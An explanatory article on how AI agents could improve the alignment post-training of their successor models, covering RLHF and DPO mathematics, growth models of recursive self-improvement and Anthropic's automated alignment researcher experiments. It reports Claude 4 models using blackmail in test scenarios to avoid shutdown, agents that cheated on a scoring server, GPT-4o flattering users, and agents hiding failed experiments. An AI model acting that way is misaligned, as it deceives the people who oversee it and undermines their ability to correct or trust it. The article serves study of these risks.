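# AI agents that improve the alignment training of their successors

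## What post-training is, and how an agent's work enters the next model

Post-training is everything a developer does to a language model after it has learned to predict text. It turns the predictor into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Much of alignment, which means getting an AI system to behave as the people responsible for it intend, happens at this stage. AI agents (language models that run code and use other tools over many steps with little supervision) can now do a good deal of this work by writing training examples, judging answers and adjusting the settings of training runs. When a company uses the results to train its next model and later gives that model the same job, each model helps train its successor. Researchers disagree about whether this cycle would speed up, fade out or go wrong, and much of their disagreement is about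 how post-training works.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model starts with pre-training. Developers feed a neural network an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust it to give a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may carry on with more questions, as a web page might. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described this as a mismatch of objectives, since predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". To fix this, they trained a model called InstructGPT at OpenAI, using a method that most developers still broadly follow.

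Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for this step. Writing good answers is slow, and it is easier to judge which of two answers is better, so the contractors also ranked the model's own outputs on about 33,000 prompts. These rankings are preference data, meaning pairs of answers to the same prompt with the better one marked. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these pairs to score any answer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This step used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model did the scoring.

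These datasets are small compared with the text used in pre-training, but their effect was large. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model made better use of its knowledge, at least in the judgment of people like those who had trained it, though it had no more knowledge than GPT-3.

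Later pipelines add more stages, often reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, where a program can check the answer. The recipe for a post-training run consists of the data, the objective, the reward signal, the settings and the order of the stages. If an agent changes any part of the recipe, it also changes the resulting model.

### The mathematics of a preference

To get from marks on pairs to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, it gives the probability that a labeller prefers the answer $y_1$:

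$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad \text{where } d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the labellers' actual marks as probable as possible. Conversely, if one sort of answer beats another in 60% of otherwise equal pairs, the fitted scores differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

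Reinforcement learning then pushes the average score up, minus a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only on answers fairly like those it learned from, and because without it the assistant can collapse into giving one high-scoring answer every time. If $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the fine-tuned model, the ideal end point has a simple form:

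$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A small $\beta$ means a hard push.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged this equation in *Direct Preference Optimization* so that an answer's score measures how far training has raised its probability above the starting level. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts that measure into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the assistant on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. When an agent edits preference data, DPO therefore trains the next model directly on the edited pairs.

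### Prosaic alignment is mostly recipe work

Prosaic alignment is the effort to align models built with today's methods. It assumes that very capable AI may arrive without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works, in which case researchers should study the systems they have. Developers can change those systems mainly through training data and rewards, so the daily work focuses on these.

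For example, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios where engineers planned to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then regenerated the answers with extra instructions so that the assistant talked through its values as it declined, and the rate dropped to about 3%. A much smaller dataset, 3 million tokens of conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well even though it looked nothing like the test.

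Claude wrote much of that last dataset. It drafted and revised each prompt, answered it, and then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. When the researchers left out the final rewriting, misbehaviour rose from 1% to 19%, so that step accounted for most of the improvement.

Recipe changes can also do unintended harm. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered users and reinforced their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that partly blames a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to that assessment, this signal and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.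 The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for flattery. An agent tuning the recipe against those tests would have had no reason to reject the change.

### How the work passed from people to models

InstructGPT trained its reward model on human preferences. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used a model to supply some of the preferences. The team at Anthropic wrote around ten principles in plain language. A model answered prompts meant to draw out harmful replies, criticised its answers against a principle and rewrote them, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. That model then produced pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and an AI judge picked the one that better fitted a principle. The team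 combined these AI preferences with human preferences about helpfulness, trained a reward model on both and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones that had learned harmlessness from human labels, partly because earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to objectionable questions. The assistant trained on those labels could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation. People still chose the principles, in what Bai and colleagues admit was "a fairly ad hoc" way. They also warned that automating decisions might obscure them.

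In July 2023, OpenAI proposed the next step, automating the research itself. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set out a plan to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to run the work at scale. The company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured and gave itself four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said on the podcast AXRP (*Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023) that they would first train the automated researcher and then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

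OpenAI argued for the plan on the grounds that existing methods depend on human judgement, and humans will not be able to reliably judge the work of systems much smarter than they are. The difficulty is in getting started, because somebody has to align the first automated researcher, and check that it is aligned, before its other work can be trusted. To address this, OpenAI planned to use AI to help evaluate AI, automate the search for bad behaviour, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests would catch them.

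The term automated alignment researcher (AAR) now covers any agent that proposes, runs and assesses alignment experiments with little human direction. By August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had used such agents to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including flattery (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, 2026).

### One change, followed round the loop

Flattery is a useful example because researchers have worked out much of its mechanism. They call it sycophancy, which means agreeing with what a user believes even when the belief is false. Human preference data encourages it to some degree. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined Anthropic's data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, other things being equal, but also more likely to prefer truthful answers. *From Preference Data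 to Personalization* (2026) analyzed three datasets and found that they encouraged agreement unevenly, often most strongly where agreeing was the right thing to do.

Suppose that in a company's data, when the user is mistaken, the answer that agrees with the user wins 60% of otherwise equal pairs. The company assigns an agent, built on its current model, to fix this. The agent finds the pairs with a mistaken user and either switches which answer is marked as better or writes a better correction, until the agreeing answer wins only 40% of the time.

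A reward model trained on the old pairs scores agreement about 0.41 higher than correction, and one trained on the repaired pairs scores it about 0.41 lower. Reinforcement learning magnifies this difference. Suppose a fine-tuned model agrees with mistaken users half the time, $\beta$ is 0.2, and, for simplicity, all agreeing answers score alike and all corrections score alike. By the formula for the ideal end point, training on the old pairs multiplies the odds of agreement by $\exp(0.41/0.2)$, roughly 7.6, so the successor (the next model, whose training uses the agent's work) agrees with mistaken users 88% of the time. Training on the repaired pairs divides the odds by the same factor, so the successor agrees 12% of the time.

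Real training is messier than this, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves more generally that optimisation increases sycophancy exactly when, among the answers the starting model would give, agreement with the user correlates with high exponentially weighted reward. The paper also shows that if the starting model is sure of its answer whatever the user thinks, there is almost no sycophancy to amplify, so an agent's repair will achieve little. A few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can also make strong optimisation increase sycophancy even when corrections score better on average, so an agent that checked only the average would miss the problem.

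The evidence has shifted on how much of a model's flattery can be changed through preference data. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models on three benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. This is fairly strong evidence that preference data is not the main source of sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about whether better preference data could reduce it, since the study used existing datasets, not ones that an agent had rewritten to discourage flattery. On the benchmark where a user pushes back against a correct answer, two of the three models became five or six points less sycophantic during the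 preference stage. Still, a sensible agent would also review the fine-tuning examples.

The company now retires the old agent and gives the successor its job. The successor is less inclined to agree, so when it reads the next batch of pairs, it may catch flattering answers that its predecessor let through. It may also be more willing to tell its supervisors that their favourite idea failed. But it may do neither, because a model could flatter users less without being any better at judging data or designing experiments.

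### When the loop would count as recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI still. Some writers use the term more strictly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds: "We are not there yet". On the looser definition people may stay involved, and what counts is whether each improvement helps to produce the next. For that to happen through post-training, three conditions have to hold:

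1. The agent's work enters the successor's training.
2. The successor is a better researcher because of it.
3. The gains do not shrink so fast from one generation to the next that they die away.

Companies already meet the condition about entry in a modest way, by training new models on data that existing models wrote. OpenAI describes fine-tuning its models on ideal answers "written by humans or existing models". Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on that kind of data. In both cases, people designed the method and models supplied content. Designing the method is more ambitious, and an agent's method counts here only if the company adopts it, however well it scores in tests on small models.

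The condition about research is harder to establish because it is a causal claim, and a successor usually differs from its predecessor in many ways at once, including more pre-training and many human ideas. To isolate the agent's contribution, a company would have to take one pre-trained model, train one copy with the old recipe and another with the agent's, and give both copies the same research tasks. It would then compare their research ability, meaning how much useful progress on recipes each copy makes with a given amount of computing and time.

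There are reasons to expect that better alignment training will make little difference to how well the next model does research. Rafailov and colleagues describe preference training as selecting desired behaviour from the "very wide knowledge and abilities" a model already has. On that view, training a model to flatter less changes its behaviour but not its abilities. Alignment training could even make the model less capable. InstructGPT got worse at several standard reading and translation tests, an effect Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax", though they recovered most of the loss by mixing some pre-training back in. But research also depends partly on conduct, and an agent that admits uncertainty and reports its failures wastes less of its own and other people's time.

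Whether the gains die away depends on the loop gain, which is the size of one generation's improvement divided by the size of the one before. Suppose an agent's recipe adds 10 points to its successor's research ability, the successor's recipe adds 5, and the one after that adds 2.5. The loop gain is then one half, and the total never passes 20 points however long the process runs. If the loop gain stays at 1 or more, the improvements do not die away. Fixing flattery alone seems unlikely to keep them going, because once a model has stopped agreeing with false beliefs, there is no flattery left to fix. For the loop to continue, agents would have to keep finding new problems to fix that also matter to research.

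### Raising capability and raising alignment

So far "better" has meant both more capable and better behaved, but a model can improve in one way without improving in the other. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes a capabilities feedback loop, in which access to more capable AI drives further progress in capability, from a safety feedback loop. He described the safety loop in a later talk, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, as one in which increasingly powerful systems help more and more with the things that keep people safe, above all alignment research.

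Both loops can run through the same recipe. An agent's change to the recipe feeds the capability loop if it makes the successor better at research, and the alignment loop if it alters the successor's conduct in a way that carries over into the training data the successor later writes. The three conditions concern capability, so a company could have an alignment loop that works well, with each model a little more honest than the last, without recursive self-improvement.

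The alignment loop can also make successors worse, because the factor of 7.6 in the flattery example multiplies whichever lean the pairs have. If the agent tends to flatter, it will mark some flattering answers as better, the reward model will learn that lean, and reinforcement learning will enlarge it in the successor, which marks the next batch. The lean can also spread through text that doesn't look like flattery. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO can pass a teacher model's excessive agreement to another model through data on neutral subjects. Anthropic raises the same worry about misalignment in general, which is rare in today's models but "could compound as the models build their successors".

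The worst combination would be a capability loop that makes each agent more skilled than the last and an alignment loop that makes each one less trustworthy. One argument for taking this possibility seriously comes from a reader's comment on the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*. Progress in capability eventually shows up in things that are easy to count, such as revenue or chip production, whereas people can assess alignment only with their own fallible judgement. Researchers can also retry after a failure in capability work, but they may not always get that chance in alignment work.

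This contrast is overstated for flattery, because there are public benchmarks for it and an agent can test its work against them. The GPT-4o episode shows, however, that a company can fail to measure a fault even when it could. The contrast is stronger for faults that appear only after days of independent work. Observing one of these even once takes long, expensive runs, so Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability.

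## Growth models: when a better recipe leads to a still better one

Nobody has watched this loop run for ten generations, but simple models show what would have to be true for it to keep going. The simplest holds the loop gain, $k$, constant. After a first gain of 10 points, the next is worth $10k$ points, the one after that $10k^2$, and so on. When $k$ is below 1, the total never passes a fixed limit:

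$$10 + 10k + 10k^2 + \dots = \frac{10}{1-k}$$

Raising $k$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the limit from 20 points to 100. At exactly 1 there is no limit, because every generation adds another 10 points, and above 1 each step is bigger than the last.

The difference between 0.9 and 1.1 has little effect at first but a very large one in the long run. The totals are 19 and 21 points after two generations, and 65 and 159 after ten. A company that had seen only two or three generations would struggle to tell which value applied.

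### Three factors in the loop gain

The loop gain is a product, $k = a \times b \times c$. The factor $a$ is how much each point of recipe gain raises the successor's research ability. The factor $b$ is how much each point of research ability would add to the next recipe gain if improvements stayed as easy to find. They usually get harder to find, so $c$ is the share of that gain that remains after the added difficulty. With $a$ at 0.8, $b$ at 1.25 and $c$ at 0.5, $k$ is 0.5. If $a$ alone drops to 0.1, $k$ is about 0.06, and a first gain of 10 points leads to a second of less than one point.

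*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines almost the same quantity and calls it a reproduction number. It is the boost a gain gives to research, multiplied by the share of that boost that reaches the successor after testing, approval and training, and divided by the rate at which progress gets harder. A company that adopts only half of what its agents come up with therefore roughly halves $k$.

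The number $k$ counts only knock-on effects. People's own ideas and larger computers add further progress, so AI can improve quickly even when $k$ is well below 1. Burtsev points out that extra staff or chips can speed everything up without changing $k$. A weak loop still helps: in one of his scenarios, $k$ stays below 1 throughout, yet human-level AI arrives after about 21 years instead of 24, and far more capable AI after 74 years instead of 96. He chose the inputs for illustration, so the dates mean little. The more useful result is that a small early boost adds up to a large one later.

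Companies also learn from each other. Suppose two companies each have a loop gain of 0.6, and each point of improvement at one also leads to half a point at the other. If both start with a 10-point improvement, each gets 6 points from its own work and 5 from its rival's in the next round, for a total of 11. The improvements grow each round, though they would shrink if each company worked alone. This could easily apply to alignment recipes, since companies publish some of them, as Anthropic did with its fix for blackmail.

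### The economists' version

Economists usually treat growth as continuous. Their standard equation, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technology in general, looks like this when they apply it to AI:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} \propto L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is software efficiency, the amount of AI work a developer gets out of a fixed amount of computing, and $\dot A/A$ is its growth rate. $L$ is research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 41%, because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. The exponent $\beta$ (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0.5, each doubling of $A$ cuts the growth rate by 29% unless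 effort rises to compensate.

When people do all the research, effort has to keep growing just to hold the pace steady. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out what changes when AI does it instead. On a fixed stock of chips $C$, effort is $L = CA$, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. Putting that into the equation gives:

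$$\frac{\dot A}{A} \propto C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, the exponent on $A$ is positive and growth speeds up as $A$ rises. If $\lambda$ is smaller, growth slows down. For this equation, Burtsev's reproduction number is $\lambda/\beta$, so the threshold is again 1.

Davidson, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave a simpler version in a talk at Anthropic in 2023. One AI researcher takes three months to write three papers, and the findings double its efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. Because ideas have become harder to find, the next doubling takes four papers. The two researchers write them in two months, so progress speeds up despite diminishing returns. If the next doubling had taken eight papers, they would have needed four months, and progress would have slowed.

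Nobody has pinned down $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately for AI, but researchers can estimate their ratio. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the push from rising effort exactly offsets the drag from harder ideas, so $\lambda/\beta$ equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the efficiency of running AI models rises about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grow about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of 1.07. He compares this with earlier estimates:

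| Software studied | Central estimate of $\lambda/\beta$ | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, earlier estimate | 1.20 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, later estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. The estimates also come from a period when people did the research and computing power was growing fast, so they may not apply to agents working with a fixed stock of chips.

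Tadepalli also worries that the standard equation treats quantity as a substitute for quality, so that enough first-year students would equal one outstanding AI researcher. He adds a second condition, that the share of research tasks AI can do must also rise fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulated draws. He says the 49% is not a probability, because he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence. The research group Forethought used an informal argument to estimate about a 50% chance that software improvements alone could sustain an acceleration.

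Continuous equations also leave out how long each turn of the loop takes. In some of them, capability goes to infinity by a fixed date. Ord shows that this can't happen in a step-by-step model unless the time per generation shrinks towards zero, and he thinks it will reach a minimum instead. Loops that take seconds, such as an agent rewriting the program that runs it, change only a small part of what makes AI better at research and should soon run out of improvements. Loops that change pre-training take months. Post-training falls in between, faster than pre-training but with less to improve.

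### What could hold the loop back

An agent can propose a thousand changes to a recipe overnight, but someone still has to train models to find out which ones work. By one estimate, 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Suppose thinking and experiments count equally toward research effort, and doubling either one alone raises effort by 41%. If the number of chips is fixed, better AI adds only thinking, and the condition for speeding up becomes $\lambda/2 > \beta$, which none of the central estimates in the table would meet.

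That formula is a guess. The limit is looser if clever planning can replace experiments and tighter if every idea needs its own experiment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that one attempt to measure this from changes in relative prices was inconclusive. Davidson considers the need for experiments the strongest objection to a fast acceleration, but not a decisive one, because agents could catch bugs before a run starts or stop the run as soon as the answer is clear.

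The limit probably matters less for recipes than for most AI research, because many improvements to post-training need no large experiments. Davidson said in 2023 that fine-tuning often takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training. That share is now too low for many recipes because developers have since begun long reinforcement learning runs, but testing a fix for flattery still takes little computing.

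A more basic worry is that post-training may mostly bring out abilities that the model already gained in pre-training. The loop would then have a ceiling: it might run with $k$ above 1 for several generations, then stop when there was nothing left to bring out, until someone pre-trained a better model. The ceiling could be high. According to Davidson, single improvements in prompting, fine-tuning or the software around a model often helped more within some domain than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and occasionally more than a twentyfold increase. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a sceptical opinion piece, replies in effect that the recent gains come largely from reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as coding and mathematics, and need not extend to the rest of research. Large gains in one domain don't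 show that post-training adds new abilities, because the pre-trained model could already have had them. A better test would be to give the pre-trained model many attempts at a problem and see whether it ever finds the solutions that the post-trained model finds.

Ideas also run out, and agents seem to exhaust the easy ones sooner than people do. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found speed-ups cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about \$2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run with one generation of model, whereas the loop depends on whether the next generation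 would get further before levelling off.

Developers can run out of alignment faults to fix even faster. After Anthropic's fix for blackmail, any later recipe could gain at most about 3 points on that test.

Recipe work is also only one part of building a model. Cunningham and colleagues consider what happens if AI speeds up one necessary process but not another. Suppose two processes each use 50 units of computing. If agents cut one process's use by a factor of ten, the total falls from 100 to 55. Even if they cut it to zero, the total falls only to 50, so improving that process alone can at most double overall efficiency. They call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls because of the part that AI hasn't improved. They expect the largest boosts where checking results takes few resources.

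Some recent evidence suggests that agents are weaker at other parts of research. Salvaggio describes a test in which agents received the research questions behind unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference. The agents managed the engineering but did not recognise when an approach had failed and they should start over. If that weakness persists, better recipes will accumulate, but humans will still have to choose what to study, and that will limit progress.

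### How strong the loop is now

The most careful attempt to put a number on the whole loop is that of Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists that includes Parker Whitfill of METR. They avoid the phrase "recursive self-improvement" because people use it in too many ways. They ask instead whether AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. In their model it does so if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

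$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effect of capability on effort} \times \text{effect of efficiency on capability} > 1$$

They set the return to research at 1 because training efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop keeps going only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, which means about 15% more effort per point.

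The actual figure is the hardest part to find, and the economists have only a rough estimate. In a survey, Anthropic staff said that AI had made them about four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained about 16 points on the index. Spread evenly, that is a 9% productivity gain per point. The product is then a little under 0.6. In the generation-by-generation model, this would turn a first gain of 10 points into a total of about 23. The economists conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself but seems to be getting stronger.

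The 9% could be too high or too low. It may be too high because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and because a productivity gain on human tasks speeds up research as a whole by a smaller amount. It may be too low because the early points on the index probably helped research much less than the recent ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those would have been worth at least 17%, and the loop would already have passed the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, the paper's lead author, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR has since estimated that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress. This is consistent with a strengthening loop but doesn't show that its strength has passed 1, because a weak loop also speeds up progress.

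The calculation also leaves out the economic loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips, which make better AI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) included this loop in a simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* With software research fully automated and just 5% automation in other sectors, simulated growth became explosive within six years. A loop too weak to sustain itself on better software alone might therefore do so with the help of sales and factories, though recipes would play only a small part.

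### What a growth curve leaves out

All these models describe how fast some quantity grows, but they include little about what kind of AI would result. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that we lack clear frameworks for thinking about this. At an event run by the nonprofit FAR.AI in October 2026, he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing security holes in software to making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

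Conitzer thinks the answers differed so much because people had different outcomes in mind. Some imagined today's AI with far greater skill at hacking and mathematics, while others imagined AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in ways people can follow. AI might also understand the world in terms people can't grasp, so that asking for our opinion would be like asking a dog which country to move to. He doesn't know of a good argument for expecting one of these over the others.

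The growth models don't resolve the issue he raises, and Ord gives a mathematical reason. There is no agreed scale for intelligence, and the same progress can look steady on one scale and explosive on another. For example, a model's average time between mistakes would become infinite if it merely reached 100% reliability on the tasks in the test. A loop gain above 1 on one measure might therefore reflect a revolutionary increase in capability or just a very good test score.

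The gap has practical consequences. Conitzer describes a game between two developers in which starting the process gives the starter a benefit of 1 and does damage $r$ to both. If $r$ is ¼, both should start and both gain. If $r$ is ¾, each does better by starting, but both end up worse off than if neither had, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If $r$ is 1½ and the damage from two starts adds up, neither has any reason to start. The right choice depends on $r$, which nobody can estimate without a picture of the outcome.

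Conitzer is also sceptical of handing the problem to automated alignment researchers. If people fully automate alignment research, the last alignment work they do themselves will be building the automated researcher, and he doubts they can do that well without understanding what could go wrong. This objection applies less strongly to agents that tune recipes while people check the results, and Conitzer thinks some help from AI is a good idea.

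### When alignment work would be enough

Whether alignment recipes could drive a capability loop by themselves depends mostly on $a$, the effect of a recipe on research ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that changing one component need not improve a system's overall research ability, and a fix for flattery could easily be such a change. If $a$ is 0.1, $b \times c$ would have to be at least 10 for the loop to last. Each point of research ability would have to bring at least ten points of further recipe gains, even as those gains became harder to find. Nothing in the evidence on diminishing returns suggests gains that large.

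The factor could be large for a while. Suppose a fifth of an agent's results are useless because it hides failed experiments or tells its supervisors what they want to hear. A recipe that fixed this would raise the agent's useful results from 80 in every 100 to all 100, a gain of 25%, but no later recipe could repeat that gain. There may be more faults this serious than there now seem to be, because a fault does more damage when agents work for longer and people check less of their work. The size of $a$ in practice has to be measured.

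Alignment work could still push the total loop gain past 1 even if most of the gain comes from other AI research. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the gains from separate feedback loops add together. If all other AI research contributed 0.95, a contribution of 0.06 from better alignment recipes would bring the total to 1.01.

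## Experiments in which agents did the alignment training

In two Anthropic studies from 2026, agents searched for better ways to do alignment training. People chose the problems and the tests, while the agents came up with methods, trained models with them and decided what to try next. Each of the three main experiments came closer to the loop than the one before. In the first, agents worked on a labelling problem with small models, and in the third, a Claude model wrote alignment data for a stronger Claude model. The experiments give good evidence on how much agents can improve a training recipe, and some evidence on whether the improvement carries over to another model. They did not test whether the improved models had become better researchers.

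### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. The aim is to train a strong model well using only labels from a weaker model that is often wrong. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. It could equally stand in for an older model that labels its successor's training data.

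The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion that had not yet gone through post-training. In the main task, a model reads two chatbot answers and predicts which is better, which is roughly the job of a reward model. Wen and colleagues scored each method by its performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

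The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher labels 60% of pairs correctly and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 65% has a PGR of 0.25. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about \$18,000 in computing and model fees, or \$22 per agent-hour.

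Each agent worked in its own isolated environment and sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned a score. The agents shared findings and code through a forum, and nobody told them what order to work in. An earlier version with fixed steps (propose, plan, write code, run) had done worse, because it made agents start full training runs before they had checked the idea with a small test.

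The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. A second team of nine agents that received no such directions soon converged on a few similar ideas. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), that team still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers, but well below the directed team.

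One of the agents' better methods had a PGR of 0.78. It first collects the untrained student's predictions for each pair of answers, using several wordings and presenting the answers in both orders. It then estimates how error-prone the teacher is on different kinds of pairs, and combines the teacher's labels with the student's predictions to calculate the probability that each label is right. The student trains on those probabilities, and its improved predictions feed a second round of the same calculation.

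The comparison with people somewhat favors the agents, because they were free to invent new methods while the two researchers were tuning old ones. The agents could also submit to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they could gradually tune their methods to the test data, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Some agents also cheated, and Wen and colleagues disqualified those entries.

Results on fresh tasks are therefore more informative than the 0.97. The researchers applied two of the agents' top methods to judging answers to mathematics and coding problems, changing only their settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

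Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training infrastructure and data about which chat answers were more helpful. The gain was only half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that asking the model for just a single letter, A or B, was too crude a way to elicit its initial opinions. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the 0.78 method above, so the failure is little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. It does show that a large gain on a small model can shrink to almost nothing before it reaches a successor, and only the gain that reaches the successor counts towards the loop gain.

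Anthropic picked this problem because it has a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack. The company also had a longer-term reason related to recursive self-improvement. A weak-to-strong method that worked across many domains could help train agents to do tasks that nobody can score automatically, such as planning a research project. A better alignment method would then make the next agent a better researcher. The results on code and on Sonnet 4 suggest that the agents had not yet found such a general method.

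### Ten faults and one research loop

The August study moved from labelling to the faults themselves. Chen and colleagues chose ten, including sycophancy and deception, and for each picked a small open model with plenty of room to improve. The models had between 2 and 7 billion parameters. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on one fault at a time, as follows:

1. Four helper agents search the literature and write a shared survey, with instructions for reproducing each method.
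2. Five research agents receive a briefing. It defines the fault, names three to five benchmarks and gives the target model's current score on each, but includes no test questions.
3. Each research agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, ranks a few ideas and writes up the best one as a short paper, before it has any results.
4. Monitoring models check the code and the paper against the rules.
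5. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
6. A separate program scores the trained model and rejects it if its general ability has clearly fallen.
7. The score and the code go onto a shared forum, and the agent starts again in a fresh session with notes on what it has tried.

A run lasted up to 48 hours, or until progress levelled off. Across the ten faults, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

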